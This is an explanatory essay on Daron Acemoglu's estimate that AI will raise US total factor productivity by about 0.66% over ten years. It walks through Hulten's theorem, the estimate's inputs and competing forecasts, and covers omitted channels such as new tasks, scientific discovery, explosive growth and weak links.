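# Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and the Case for Modest Economic Gains

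## The question Acemoglu asked and the theorem he used

Published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth differ by a factor of a hundred or more. One of the lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. His formula multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving it brings there. Most of the later dispute is about either the formula's inputs or the effects it leaves out.

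Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the labour and capital used to make it, so it rises only when the same inputs yield more. A workshop that buys every worker a second machine will probably raise its labour productivity, but its TFP may not change, because it also uses more capital.

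A gain in TFP usually brings a somewhat larger gain in GDP, because better technology makes new investment worthwhile. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of national income. Acemoglu puts that share at 0.43, so the multiplier is about 1.75 and a 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a 1.16% gain in GDP. When he allows for a bigger investment boom, like the one that followed earlier automation, the GDP gain reaches 1.56%. He does not count that last increase as a benefit to households, since they consume less to fund the additional investment.

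### The forecasts he answered

Acemoglu argued against two well-known forecasts from 2023. In March, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth and eventually raise world GDP by 7%. Bloomberg News' *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* noted that US productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022, so the forecast implied that the growth rate would more than double.

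Compounded over ten years, 1.5 points a year makes output per worker about 16% higher. This is comparable with Acemoglu's GDP figures of 1.16% to 1.56%, because he holds the number of workers fixed, and it is more than ten times as large. Part of the gap arises because Hatzius and colleagues counted their ten years from the point at which adoption has become widespread, while Acemoglu counted from the present. Neither the bank's short public version, Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, nor Acemoglu's account mentions the condition about adoption. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, a further forecast that did attach dates, put the addition to US growth at 0.4 points by 2034, still well above Acemoglu's figure but much nearer to it.

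The other forecast came from the consulting firm McKinsey. Acemoglu cites it as saying that AI and other automation technologies together could raise GDP growth in advanced economies by as much as 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year over the coming decade. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) gives a wider range for the world, adding 0.5 to 3.4 points a year to productivity growth up to 2040, with only 0.1 to 0.6 points of that from generative AI. Acemoglu's own estimate is near the bottom of the generative AI range, since 1.16% over ten years is roughly 0.12 points a year. He also cites McKinsey as forecasting a boost of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion from generative AI. McKinsey's figure for generative AI is $6.1 to $7.9 trillion a year, and the larger range also includes the $11 to $17.7 trillion it expects from other kinds of AI and analytics. Acemoglu's and McKinsey's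 forecasts still differ, but by less than the headline numbers suggest.

Other forecasts are far higher than both. Acemoglu mentions the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose baseline has GDP doubling in ten years.

### Why several figures circulate

The April 2024 draft put the TFP gain at 0.71%, or 0.55% after an adjustment for tasks that are hard for AI to learn, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, where there is no clear record of which past answers were right. The final version lowered these figures to 0.66% and 0.53%. It appeared online in October 2024 and in print in *Economic Policy* in 2025. Some sources still give the old figures, including the journal's own summary for the public, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Others, such as a summary by MIT Sloan, give a figure of about 1%, which refers to GDP.

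A worse mistake is to read the estimate as a yearly rate. Acemoglu estimates a total rise of 0.66% over ten years, which he converts to about 0.064% a year (plain division gives 0.066%). A rise of 0.66 percentage points *every year* would compound to nearly 7% over the decade, ten times as much. The economist Tyler Cowen, a leading critic of the estimate, warned his readers about this mistake when the draft came out, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He added that he would have found 0.71 points a year plausible, which is close to the misread figure.

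### An economy made of tasks

The estimate rests on a task-based model that Acemoglu had developed in earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In this model, the economy makes a single final good by combining many tasks. Either labour or capital, which includes software, can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. If we rank the tasks by how well people do them relative to machines, capital does those below a certain point and labour does those above it, and automation moves that point upward.

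The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how readily more of one can make up for less of another. Acemoglu sets it at about 0.5. Any value below one means that the tasks are complements, so the scarce ones limit output.

AI can raise productivity in this economy through four channels. The most familiar is automation, in which AI takes over tasks that people used to do, such as summarising text, classifying data or recognising images. AI can also help workers with the tasks they keep. A programmer who no longer writes routine code has more time for planning and debugging, and may get better at both. Third, AI can improve the performance of tasks that machines already do, such as inventory control, which Acemoglu calls the deepening of automation. Finally, AI may make new tasks possible, meaning work or products that did not exist before. Acemoglu also includes the reorganisation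 of whole businesses around AI in this last channel.

Acemoglu's estimate covers automation and help to workers. He doesn't need to separate the two, because a dollar saved on a task adds the same amount to productivity whether a machine did the work or a person did it faster. He leaves out deepening, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over, and he cites data in which occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots. This argument is more convincing for robots than for software, since one of his own examples of deepening is IT security, where generative AI has obvious uses. He discusses new tasks but leaves them out of the total. When he calls 0.66% an upper bound, he means a bound on the gains from automation and help to workers.

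### Hulten's theorem

To get from savings on single tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The derivation is short. Let the economy have *n* tasks, and let task *i* have output *yᵢ* and price *pᵢ*. GDP is the sum of the outputs at their prices:

GDP = *p₁y₁* + *p₂y₂* + … + *pₙyₙ*

Now suppose that AI makes a few of these tasks slightly more productive. The direct effect is that those tasks yield more from the same inputs. But workers and machines will also move between tasks, and prices will change. It seems we would have to trace all these changes before we could say anything about the total.

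Hulten's insight was that for small changes in productivity we can ignore reallocation and price changes. In a competitive economy, firms have already put labour and capital where they are worth most, so the last hour of work adds the same value in every task. Moving an hour from invoicing to sales therefore loses as much value in invoicing as it adds in sales. After a small improvement in productivity, the gain from reallocation is second-order, meaning that it varies with the square of the improvement, so an improvement one tenth the size brings a reallocation gain only one hundredth the size. This is an application of the envelope theorem. For the same reason, we can hold prices at their old values.

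Only the direct effect remains:

change in GDP = *p₁* × (change in *y₁*) + … + *pₙ* × (change in *yₙ*)

Dividing both sides by GDP turns this into percentages:

% change in GDP = sum over all tasks of (*pᵢyᵢ* / GDP) × (% change in *yᵢ*)

The term *pᵢyᵢ* / GDP is the task's share of GDP. Since the total amounts of labour and capital have stayed the same, any rise in GDP is a rise in TFP. And getting a few per cent more output from the same inputs is, near enough, the same thing as getting the old output at a few per cent less cost. If we group the affected tasks together, we have the formula that Acemoglu uses:

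**TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost savings**

Suppose a small country has a GDP of $10 billion, and invoicing accounts for 5% of it, or $500 million. AI cuts the cost of invoicing by 20%, which frees labour and capital worth $100 million a year. These move to other tasks, where they produce about as much as they cost. GDP therefore rises by about $100 million, or 1%, which is invoicing's share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving (5% × 20%). An exact calculation, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, gives a gain of 1.06%, so the approximation is close for a change of this size.

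Acemoglu likes the theorem mainly because it "disciplines" forecasts, and he is right about this regardless of his own numbers. We can use the formula to work out what a larger forecast requires. The forecast by Hatzius and colleagues implies a 16% gain in output per worker, which corresponds to a TFP gain of about 9% at Acemoglu's ratio of GDP to TFP. To get that from cost savings alone, AI would have to cut costs by 30% in tasks that make up 30% of GDP. This is a definite claim, and one can look for evidence about it. The theorem also holds whatever technology is used within each task, so disputing how an office or a factory works is not enough to reject the formula.

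### Where the theorem holds

The theorem assumes, among other things, that markets are competitive, and a good part of the criticism of Acemoglu amounts to denying one of its conditions. If some firms can charge well above cost, or if badly run firms survive for years, labour and capital are not where they are worth most, and moving them brings a gain or loss that the formula misses. Cowen makes this kind of objection when he complains that Acemoglu "never considered" the benefit of driving the least productive firms out of business. The model excludes such firms. Acemoglu had already said in a footnote that a non-competitive version of his framework would not materially change the results, though he does not work out the case of AI there.

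Production must also have constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output and growth alone does not make production cheaper. The changes must be small, because the second-order terms we dropped matter when AI makes a large part of the economy much cheaper.

The remaining condition is a fixed list of tasks. A task that did not exist last year had no share of GDP and no old cost, so there is nothing to multiply. Cowen, who presses this point hardest, argues that in economic terms a new good's price was infinite before it arrived, and that the gain from its arrival can far exceed the gain from making an old good a little cheaper. On Marginal Revolution he called the method "misleading altogether" and said he would object to it even if the estimate turned out to be right. That seems too strong, because a formula for the savings on existing work is useful as long as nobody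 treats the result as a forecast of everything AI will do.

Acemoglu names two large possibilities that his estimate leaves out. One is a rapid transformation of the whole economy, up to what some writers call a singularity. He says that this cannot be completely ruled out but that he sees no evidence of it so far. The other is a revolution in science. He knew of Google DeepMind's advances in protein folding and in the search for new crystal structures, but he thought large-scale effects of this sort unlikely within ten years. He therefore held constant the terms in his model through which better science would raise productivity everywhere, so science contributes nothing to the 0.66% by assumption. Cowen answered that if large gains arrive in years ten to fifteen, an estimate that stops at year ten is misleading even if it is literally correct.

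## From four numbers to 0.66 percent, and what other numbers give

Acemoglu's formula has two terms, and he builds each of them from two numbers. The GDP share of affected tasks is the share that AI could do or speed up substantially (20%) times the fraction of those tasks in which using it would pay (23%). The average cost saving is the saving on labour (27%) times labour's share of the cost of those tasks (53.5%). Together they give:

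**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066**

Acemoglu estimates that AI affects 4.6% of GDP and cuts costs in that part of the economy by 14.4%. He took the inputs from other people's data and warned that nobody can yet estimate either figure accurately.

### Which tasks AI could do

The 20% comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). They took some 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database covering about a thousand occupations, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu uses the version of the ratings that allows for software that developers had yet to build on top of language models. He kept the tasks rated above 50%, set the rest to zero, and weighted each occupation by its total wages. This gave 20% of US pay, which he treats as 20% of GDP.

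Acemoglu seems to have made a mistake here, which Arnon explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories, according to whether AI could do none of the work, up to 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. They scored these categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages of the work AI could do. He therefore dropped the tasks scored 0.5 because he thought AI could do only half of each, when the category covers tasks of which AI can do 50 to 90%. This left only the tasks of which AI could do at least 90%.

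Arnon puts the middle category back, weights each category by the midpoint of its range, and gets 40%. Using the original scores instead gives 38%, so the choice of weights hardly matters. Replacing 20% with 40% and changing nothing else doubles Acemoglu's estimate to 1.3%. Acemoglu's stated rule is to keep everything above 50%, though one could defend a strict cut-off on the ground that firms will hesitate to use AI for work it can't nearly finish.

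### Where using AI would pay

AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the worker who does it now. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied this problem for computer vision, software that interprets images. In one example, a bakery has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone off. A camera system that did this would save the bakery $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run. Svanberg and colleagues made the same comparison for 414 tasks across US businesses, after asking people who knew each job how accurate a replacement would have to be. They found that automation would cost less than workers for tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

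Acemoglu describes the 23% as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues calculated it "at today's costs". They projected that if the cost of a system fell by 50% a year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Acemoglu left these projections out of his main estimate because cheaper chips do not make programmers or data cheaper. As a check, he tried a cost decline of 10% a year, which he considers aggressive, and got a TFP gain of about 0.9%.

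None of the other inputs has a date either. Eloundou and colleagues did not say when AI would reach the tasks they rated, and the experiments on savings measured tools that already existed. The ten-year horizon is therefore Acemoglu's own assumption, and the formula would give the same 0.66% if he had called it a five-year or a twenty-year forecast.

Acemoglu also applies the 23% result for vision tasks, which account for only 1.6% of US pay, to all the work that AI could do. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no other source. Arnon's estimate uses the same 23% and so has the same weakness. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* defends the extrapolation, arguing that vision and language systems are similar enough to have similar economic effects.

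I doubt that they are similar in the respect that matters here, which is the cost of adapting a system to each firm.

In the vision study, automation is often unprofitable mainly because each system costs about $1.8 million to build and $240,000 a year to maintain, which only a large firm can recover. The profitable share rose to 49% when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, and to 88% when they assumed that one system could serve the whole economy. A language model sold by subscription is closer to these cases than to the bakery's camera. Svanberg and colleagues note that language skills carry over between settings better than vision does, and that firms already hold plenty of text, though they expect many uses to need further training on a firm's own information.

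Later work by several of the same researchers makes the scale of deployment look even more important. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to workers, which is often cheapest because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. It finds that only about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each firm builds its own system, and much more when firms share one. For language models, 23% is probably too low, and using 49% instead would raise Acemoglu's estimate to 1.4%.

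### How much AI saves

The 27% is the average result of two experiments with early tools. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and found that those with ChatGPT took 40% less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer service staff an AI assistant, and found that the staff resolved 14% more problems per hour.

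The customer service and writing studies use different measures. Someone who resolves 14% more problems per hour spends about 12% less time on each, so the average time saving is 26% and the TFP gain is 0.64%. Treating the 14% as a time saving makes little difference here, but the error grows quickly with larger gains. The gap between the two studies matters more, since the customer service study alone would give 0.34% and the writing study alone 0.98%. In a third experiment, programmers using GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Acemoglu left it out because they all wrote the same simple web server in a language the tool handled well. Including it raises the estimate to 0.89%.

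He also ignored quality, which rose by 18% in the writing experiment and fell slightly, if at all, in customer service. He did not subtract what firms pay for the AI, so his estimated saving is somewhat too high.

More recent tools save more time. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 language models or no AI. Those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute. Base pay was a fixed sum per task, so this corresponds to about 45% less time, which would raise Acemoglu's estimate to 1.1%. The gains were much smaller on tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants worked through a chat window with limited access to tools, so we can infer little from these smaller gains about the AI agents of late 2026.

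Acemoglu's labour saving of 27% also doesn't match his measure of exposure well. If he counts only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of, we would expect it to save more labour than that, even after including the time people spend checking its output. A 27% saving fits better with the wider definition that gives 40% exposure.

The labour share is the least controversial input. The experiments measured workers' time, but tasks also use offices, computers and machines, and Acemoglu assumes that AI does not make these cheaper. He puts labour's share at 53.5% in the industries where AI could do the most, and 57.6% in the whole economy. His April 2024 draft used 57%, which gives 0.71% instead of 0.66%.

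### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu gives a lower figure of 0.53% in case the experiments covered work that is unusually easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. Hard tasks lack these, so AI has to learn from what people usually do, and he expects it to do no better than they do on average.

To separate easy tasks from hard ones, Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the verbs in the task descriptions. They put "compute", "transcribe" and "draft" in the easy group, and "diagnose", "advise" and "care" in the hard one. They also classified broader types of work activity, grouped tasks with similar wording, and labelled 500 tasks by hand. They then used a statistical model trained on those labels to estimate the probability that each of the 4,089 exposed tasks was easy. The probability was 98% for maintaining equipment service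 records and about 10% for interviewing credit card applicants. Weighted by pay, 73% of exposed work came out as easy.

For the remaining 27%, Acemoglu assumes labour savings of 7%, half of what the customer service study found. He had no data on such tasks and calls his assumptions speculative. The adjusted sum is:

**0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 = 0.0053**

The first product covers easy tasks and the second covers hard ones. Even if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would still be 0.48%, so this adjustment matters less than any of the doubts about exposure, profitability or savings.

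Merali's experiment gives some evidence on whether the distinction still holds. On analytical tasks such as interpreting results and writing reports, which have no simple formula for success, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 with expert graders, while professionals without AI averaged 3.5. But the graders judged the quality of the reports, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked. That check would be closer to what Acemoglu means by an objective outcome. Professionals who used the best models averaged about 4.3, below what the models scored alone.

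The models of late 2026 are stronger than those in the experiment, and it seems unlikely that AI will generally stay near average human performance on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Some of Acemoglu's hard tasks may remain with people for other reasons. However much AI learns, a court wants testimony from a witness, and a patient may want care from a person.

### From productivity to GDP and wages

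The adjustment for hard tasks also lowers the GDP gain, from 1.16% to 0.93%, or from 1.56% to 1.4% with an investment boom. With this adjustment, Acemoglu finds that average wages rise by about 0.8% over the decade. Inequality between education groups changes little, but women with less education may see losses. Since GDP rises by more than wages, capital's share of national income rises by about 0.31 percentage points.

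### What other inputs give

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with two alternative sets. One is from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024 and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years. The other is from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues from Anthropic's research institute. The table adds Arnon's and Merali's inputs.

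| Estimate | Tasks AI could do | Share of those where firms use it | Labour saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | not given | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
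| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Merali | 19.9% | all | 175% (see below) | 57% | 19.9% in 10 years |

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure figure with theirs gives a TFP gain of 2.0%. Replacing only his profitable share gives 1.4%, and replacing only his savings figure gives 1.0%. Because the differences multiply, forecasters who disagree moderately about each step can reach very different results.

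With the alternative inputs discussed above (exposure of 40%, a profitable share of 49% and savings of 45%), the TFP gain is 4.7%, seven times Acemoglu's figure. This is probably too high for a ten-year forecast, because it assumes that every firm that could profit from AI uses it, and that savings from short experiments carry over to ordinary work. But it shows that Acemoglu's modest result depends mostly on his inputs rather than on the theorem.

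Arnon accounts for slow adoption by adding a timetable based on the spread of personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. Arnon projects that AI's contribution to TFP growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s and then fade, leaving TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Korinek and colleagues put the OECD's estimates in the same range as their own modest scenario.

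### The 20% estimate

Merali's much larger figure depends on an error. He starts from the 81% gain in his experiment and assumes that better models will keep cutting the time per task by 8% a year. After five years, workers with AI would produce 2.75 times as much per hour as workers without it, a gain of 175%. He then multiplies:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

The middle number should be a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour means spending 64% less time on each task. With 0.64 as the middle number, the formula gives about 7%. The formula is an approximation that is less accurate for changes this large, so an exact calculation, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, gives a different result of about 8.5%.

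Merali also drops the profitable share, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. That is a fair reason to go above 23%, but he leaves out the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work and in effect assumes that firms will use it for every task it could do. Restoring the 23% lowers the corrected figure to about 1.7%.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Instead of Acemoglu's profitable share, Korinek and colleagues use the fraction of the work in affected tasks that people or firms actually do with AI. They measure savings in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. For mid-2026, their starting point, they put the affected share of tasks at 14% and the use of AI within those tasks at 10%. With the smallest of their savings, these values imply that AI has already raised TFP by about 0.25%, more than a third of Acemoglu's ten-year total. This figure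 is calculated from estimated inputs, and nobody has observed it in productivity statistics.

From there, the scenarios differ in how fast each input rises by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. GDP ends up 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, and 8.3% higher in the substantial one.

In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4% higher after six years, and GDP grows by 15.4% in the final year alone. The first figure is the total gain over the period, while the second is the growth rate at its end. Most of the gain comes late because the affected share, the use of AI and the saving per task all rise together and are multiplied. TFP grows by 7.3% in the final year, compared with 1% without AI.

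Capital accounts for the other eight points or so of GDP growth. By 2030 AI does about half of the work that office workers and professionals did in 2025, which creates a huge demand for computers and data centres. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 55%, so each percentage point of capital growth adds more to output than before. How much capital grows depends on how readily investors supply the money. Korinek and colleagues assume a stronger response than past saving rates would suggest, because investors around the world can finance data centres and builders can finish them in a year or two. With a weaker response, GDP in 2030 is 21% rather than 32% higher than without AI.

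Hulten's approximation is fairly accurate even here. Multiplying the four inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, compared with 13.4% in the full model. Faster research adds less than 1% to output per worker in every scenario, though Korinek and colleagues think this is probably too low because they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

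## What the formula leaves out: new tasks, science and near-complete automation

Acemoglu's formula covers savings on work that people already do. Electricity and the internet also led to new products and jobs, and Acemoglu accepts that AI could do the same. In his model, new tasks can raise productivity more than savings on existing tasks do. He gives three reasons for leaving new tasks out.

The simplest reason Acemoglu leaves out new tasks is a lack of data, since the studies he draws on rate only existing tasks. He puts more weight on the priorities of the technology industry, which he thinks cares mainly about automation and about making money from personal data, such as through search and advertising. He also expects many useful new tasks to need new institutions and regulations, which take time.

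Acemoglu would like the industry to build AI tools that give workers reliable information about specific problems. An electrician could use one to fix an unfamiliar fault sooner, and a teacher could use one to find out which pupils are stuck on which part of a subject. He thinks the gains from such tools could be much bigger than anything in his estimate, but that companies are building general conversational systems instead. He expects this to continue, and supports that forecast mainly with his own earlier writing. If the forecast is wrong, his 0.66% estimate omits a large gain.

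Acemoglu does quantify the effect of harmful new tasks, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks, which earn money while leaving people worse off. He starts from an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which college students wanted an average of $53 a month to give up TikTok or Instagram while everyone else stayed. But they would also have paid $19 a month for everyone in their network, themselves included, to leave. Many of them seem to use the platforms because their friends do.

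If a platform managed to collect the full $53, each dollar of revenue would come with a loss to users of 36 cents (19/53). Acemoglu applies this ratio to the revenue of five large social media and advertising companies, plus spending on cyberattacks and on defence against them. Together these come to about 2% of US GDP:

**0.02 × 0.36 = 0.0072**

On these numbers, AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. (The body of the published paper misprints the loss as 0.072%.) The calculation shows how GDP can mislead, but it is poor evidence of the harm's size. The 2% is what these companies already earn, and more than half of it is the worldwide revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. Acemoglu concedes that much search advertising income may have nothing to do with manipulation.

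*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the channels he leaves out matter most. It also complains that he gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that bad new tasks will outweigh good ones, and accuses him of "motivated reasoning". The harmful tasks don't affect his 0.66% figure, but the complaint that he treats harms and benefits unevenly is fair. Acemoglu used one experiment with students to guess at the harms, and he could have made an equally rough guess at the benefits.

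### Discoveries in mathematics and science

Acemoglu left out science because he thought it would be too slow to matter within ten years, but he accepted that large advances would change the result. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that his estimates would rise considerably if AI became better at finding "new materials, new drugs or new services".

The large advances in mathematics took about two years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) wrote that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening and pointed to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. This success fits Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks quite well, because mathematicians can check a proof, which gives AI a clear measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu makes a similar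 point about protein folding, where researchers can compare a predicted shape with the real one.

A result like this does little for productivity by itself. Engineers who design aircraft or pipelines already solve the fluid equations approximately on computers, and a proof about the exact solutions doesn't speed up those calculations. A faster algorithm would help sooner, because anyone can copy it into existing software, though only firms that run such calculations would save money. People still have to make and test a new drug or material and build factories for it.

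In the economist Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, how much AI can speed up a field of research depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the field back. This would explain why the prospects differ so much between fields. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports scenarios in which AI takes over the non-physical work of research. In these scenarios, scientific output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics, which involve little physical work.

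The evidence on scientists' use of AI is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of the natural sciences in which researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. Productive researchers may simply adopt AI sooner, and papers do not necessarily lead to products. In drug development, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs and in firms with enough expertise to screen out false positives.

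Acemoglu probably misjudged when the discoveries would come, but he may still be roughly right about when they will raise output. Even so, zero is too low an estimate of science's contribution over ten years.

### How growth could feed on itself

A much bigger omission is the possibility that AI takes over most work and growth keeps accelerating. Explosive growth usually means that world output rises by more than 30% a year. Tom Davidson made the case for taking this seriously in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His argument goes roughly as follows:

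1. Everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and machines should therefore double output even with the old ideas, and any new ideas add to that.
2. For most of history, growth fed on itself through population. Better ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children.
3. AI that can do people's work would restart the loop, because companies can spend their profits on more chips, and each chip running AI is in effect an extra worker.
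4. Some of these extra workers would do research, which leads to better AI and cheaper chips, and so to more workers.

Ordinary investment doesn't have this effect because it runs into diminishing returns. If capital's share of income is 0.43, the figure Acemoglu uses, the standard textbook formula implies that doubling the capital stock raises output by only about 35%, because the number of workers stays the same. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and the economy could invest the extra output in doubling them again.

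Davidson gave a probability above 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, according to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023). The argument for such rapid growth is most convincing if AI can do everything, and it is less clear what happens if AI can do only some of the work.

The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE to study this intermediate stage. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. These results surprised them because GATE, like Acemoglu's model, treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, close to his 0.5.

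They then added three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another. With all three in place, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth becomes explosive at around full automation.

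The dates in the model are much less believable. On its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of its output. The obstacles to investment reduce this to about 15%, which is still far more than the world actually invested. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, such as fear of regulation, but don't settle on one.

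This gap also casts doubt on the growth figures, since the AI workforce in GATE depends on that investment. With less investment, AI would take longer to reach 30% of tasks, and there would be fewer AI workers when it did. GATE also leaves out slow adoption and the robots needed for manual work. But it leaves out TFP growth too, and including that would make its results more extreme. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be 99% sure either way about explosive growth this century.

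### Weak links

Many economists reply that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from automating the rest. Charles Jones, a growth economist, illustrates this with computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute and what to do with the answer. Jones calls such tasks weak links.

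To see how strong the effect is, suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each, and no machines. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the task outputs, which is 100 divided by the sum of 1/*y* over all tasks, where *y* is a task's output. Each worker produces one unit, so total output is 1.

Now AI does half of the tasks for nothing, in unlimited amounts. For these tasks 1/*y* falls to zero. The 50 workers who did them move to the other 50 tasks, which now have two workers each and produce two units. The sum is 50 × ½ = 25, and output is 100/25 = 4. In general, if a share *s* of tasks becomes free:

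**output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s*)²**

Because of weak links, output rises only fourfold even when AI provides an infinite amount of half of what the economy needs. A fourfold rise is still enormous by historical standards, and its effect on yearly growth depends on how long it takes. The last two columns below show the yearly growth from automation alone.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplied by | Growth if it takes 10 years | Growth if it takes 50 years |
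|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 4.6% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 50% | 4 | 14.9% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 90% | 100 | 58.5% a year | 9.6% a year |

Both sides can accept this arithmetic. It makes GATE's result for 30% of tasks look less strange, since making 30% of tasks free roughly doubles output, and doubling in four years means growth of almost 20% a year. Acemoglu's estimate is so low because he assumes that AI cuts the cost of the work it takes over by only 14.4%, not because of weak links. If AI did that work, which he puts at 4.6% of the economy, for free, output in this example would rise by about 10%. The two sides disagree about how much of the work AI will take over, how cheaply, and above all how soon.

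Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that within a given task, the productivity of machines has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. The main benefit of automation is therefore that it moves tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. In an earlier draft, they calculated that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, essentially all TFP growth in US private business up to 2023 would have disappeared, even though the existing machines kept getting better. This is good evidence that improving the tasks already automated adds little to productivity growth while people still do the rest.

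When Jones and Tonetti extend their model into the future and let AI automate research too, growth accelerates, but slowly. Princeton's summary (2026) of their work describes three long-run scenarios. If AI eventually automates every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy. If people keep some tasks permanently, growth eventually slows again. The baseline scenario falls between these two, with human tasks dwindling but never quite vanishing. All three take decades to reach explosive growth.

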